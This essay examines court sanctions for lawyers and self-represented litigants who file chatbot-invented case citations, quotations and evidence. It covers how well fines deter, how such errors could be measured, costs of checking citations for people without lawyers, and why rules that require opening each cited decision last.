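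Training doesn't always keep fabricated quotations out of court filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a document with quotations that didn't exist. When the court pointed out the error, he removed the quotation marks without opening the decisions to check what they said, and left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500.

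These are only the failures that reached a court, so they leave out lawyers who read a warning and then checked every case. But they do show that a lack of information isn't the only cause. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that lawyers blame unchecked citations on a lack of time. In the cost model for checking, a penalty should help by raising the loss from a missed error, but the median recorded amount in American lawyers' cases is only $3,000, and most cases have no recorded amount. If a court caught one unchecked brief in 100 and charged that sum, the average cost would be $30 a brief, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time. Embarrassment and the risk of suspension add to the penalty, perhaps by a lot.

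Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls for courts to publish totals of the penalties they impose, because no data show whether orders or larger fines deter anyone. Totals would help, but they would reflect only the errors judges notice. Because federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, a better test would compare filings before judges in the same district with and without a standing order, using the same automatic citation checker on all of them. If five in 1,000 filings in the group without an order contained an invented case, researchers would need about 9,400 filings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall by half. A person would have to check each flagged citation, since checkers often flag real cases that are missing from free databases.

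### One vivid failure

Judges wrote most of these rules in response to *Mata*, and lawyers who have heard of that case know to look for cases that don't exist. That may leave them less prepared for other errors. Of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database when Demir used it, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Models also invent evidence. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court penalised a lawyer because ChatGPT had made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer could look up every citation in such a brief and still miss the false testimony.

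Recent proposals are broader. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of past rulings, according to Demir. Neither proposal would catch a missing precedent or an invented fact about the case, so a complete rule would also require lawyers to compare factual statements with the record and search for decisions that go against their position.

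### People without lawyers

Court orders work worst for people who represent themselves. Many of them won't know that a judge has a standing order, and bar associations have no authority over them. These litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted. Panelists at a Stanford conference estimated that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

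Users may also start from a mistaken idea of the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a chatbot may build its answer on that mistake. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cases could be real and correctly described but concern the wrong legal question.

Even people who want to check a citation may not be able to afford it. *Who Checks the Citations?* points out that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query and that the free ones are incomplete. In Canada, one free public database covers decisions from all courts, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect anyone to look up a case. American courts that punish unchecked citations without offering such a service are requiring a check that some people can't make.

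*Who Checks the Citations?* recommends that courts add advice on AI to the help they already give people without lawyers. This could be a short note on the form: "Chatbots invent court decisions and misdescribe real ones. Open every decision you cite and find the passage you rely on. If you can't find the decision, ask the help desk before you cite it." People would see the note when they need it, and it refers them to the help desk because a decision they can't find may still be real.

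### Why a rule about checking lasts longer

Starr's description of chatbots was more accurate in 2023 than it is now, but his instruction to check their text against a reliable source is just as useful. Reading each cited case exposes invented decisions, false quotations and misdescribed rulings, no matter which model wrote them or how often it makes such errors.

The instruction stays useful only if it names the right check. "Use a legal database" was clear until the databases added AI-generated summaries, but "Open the decision and find the passage" still works. A dated description of the failure is also worth adding, because people are more likely to check carefully if they know what they might find.

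A hospital can write its rule on doses the same way, by telling staff to open the drug reference entry rather than rely on an AI summary of it. It also has to decide what to punish. Several courts have said that lawyers who admitted an error at once would probably have received a lighter penalty. If the hospital punishes staff for skipping the check or hiding a mistake, but not for reporting one, it will learn about failures that its own tests missed.
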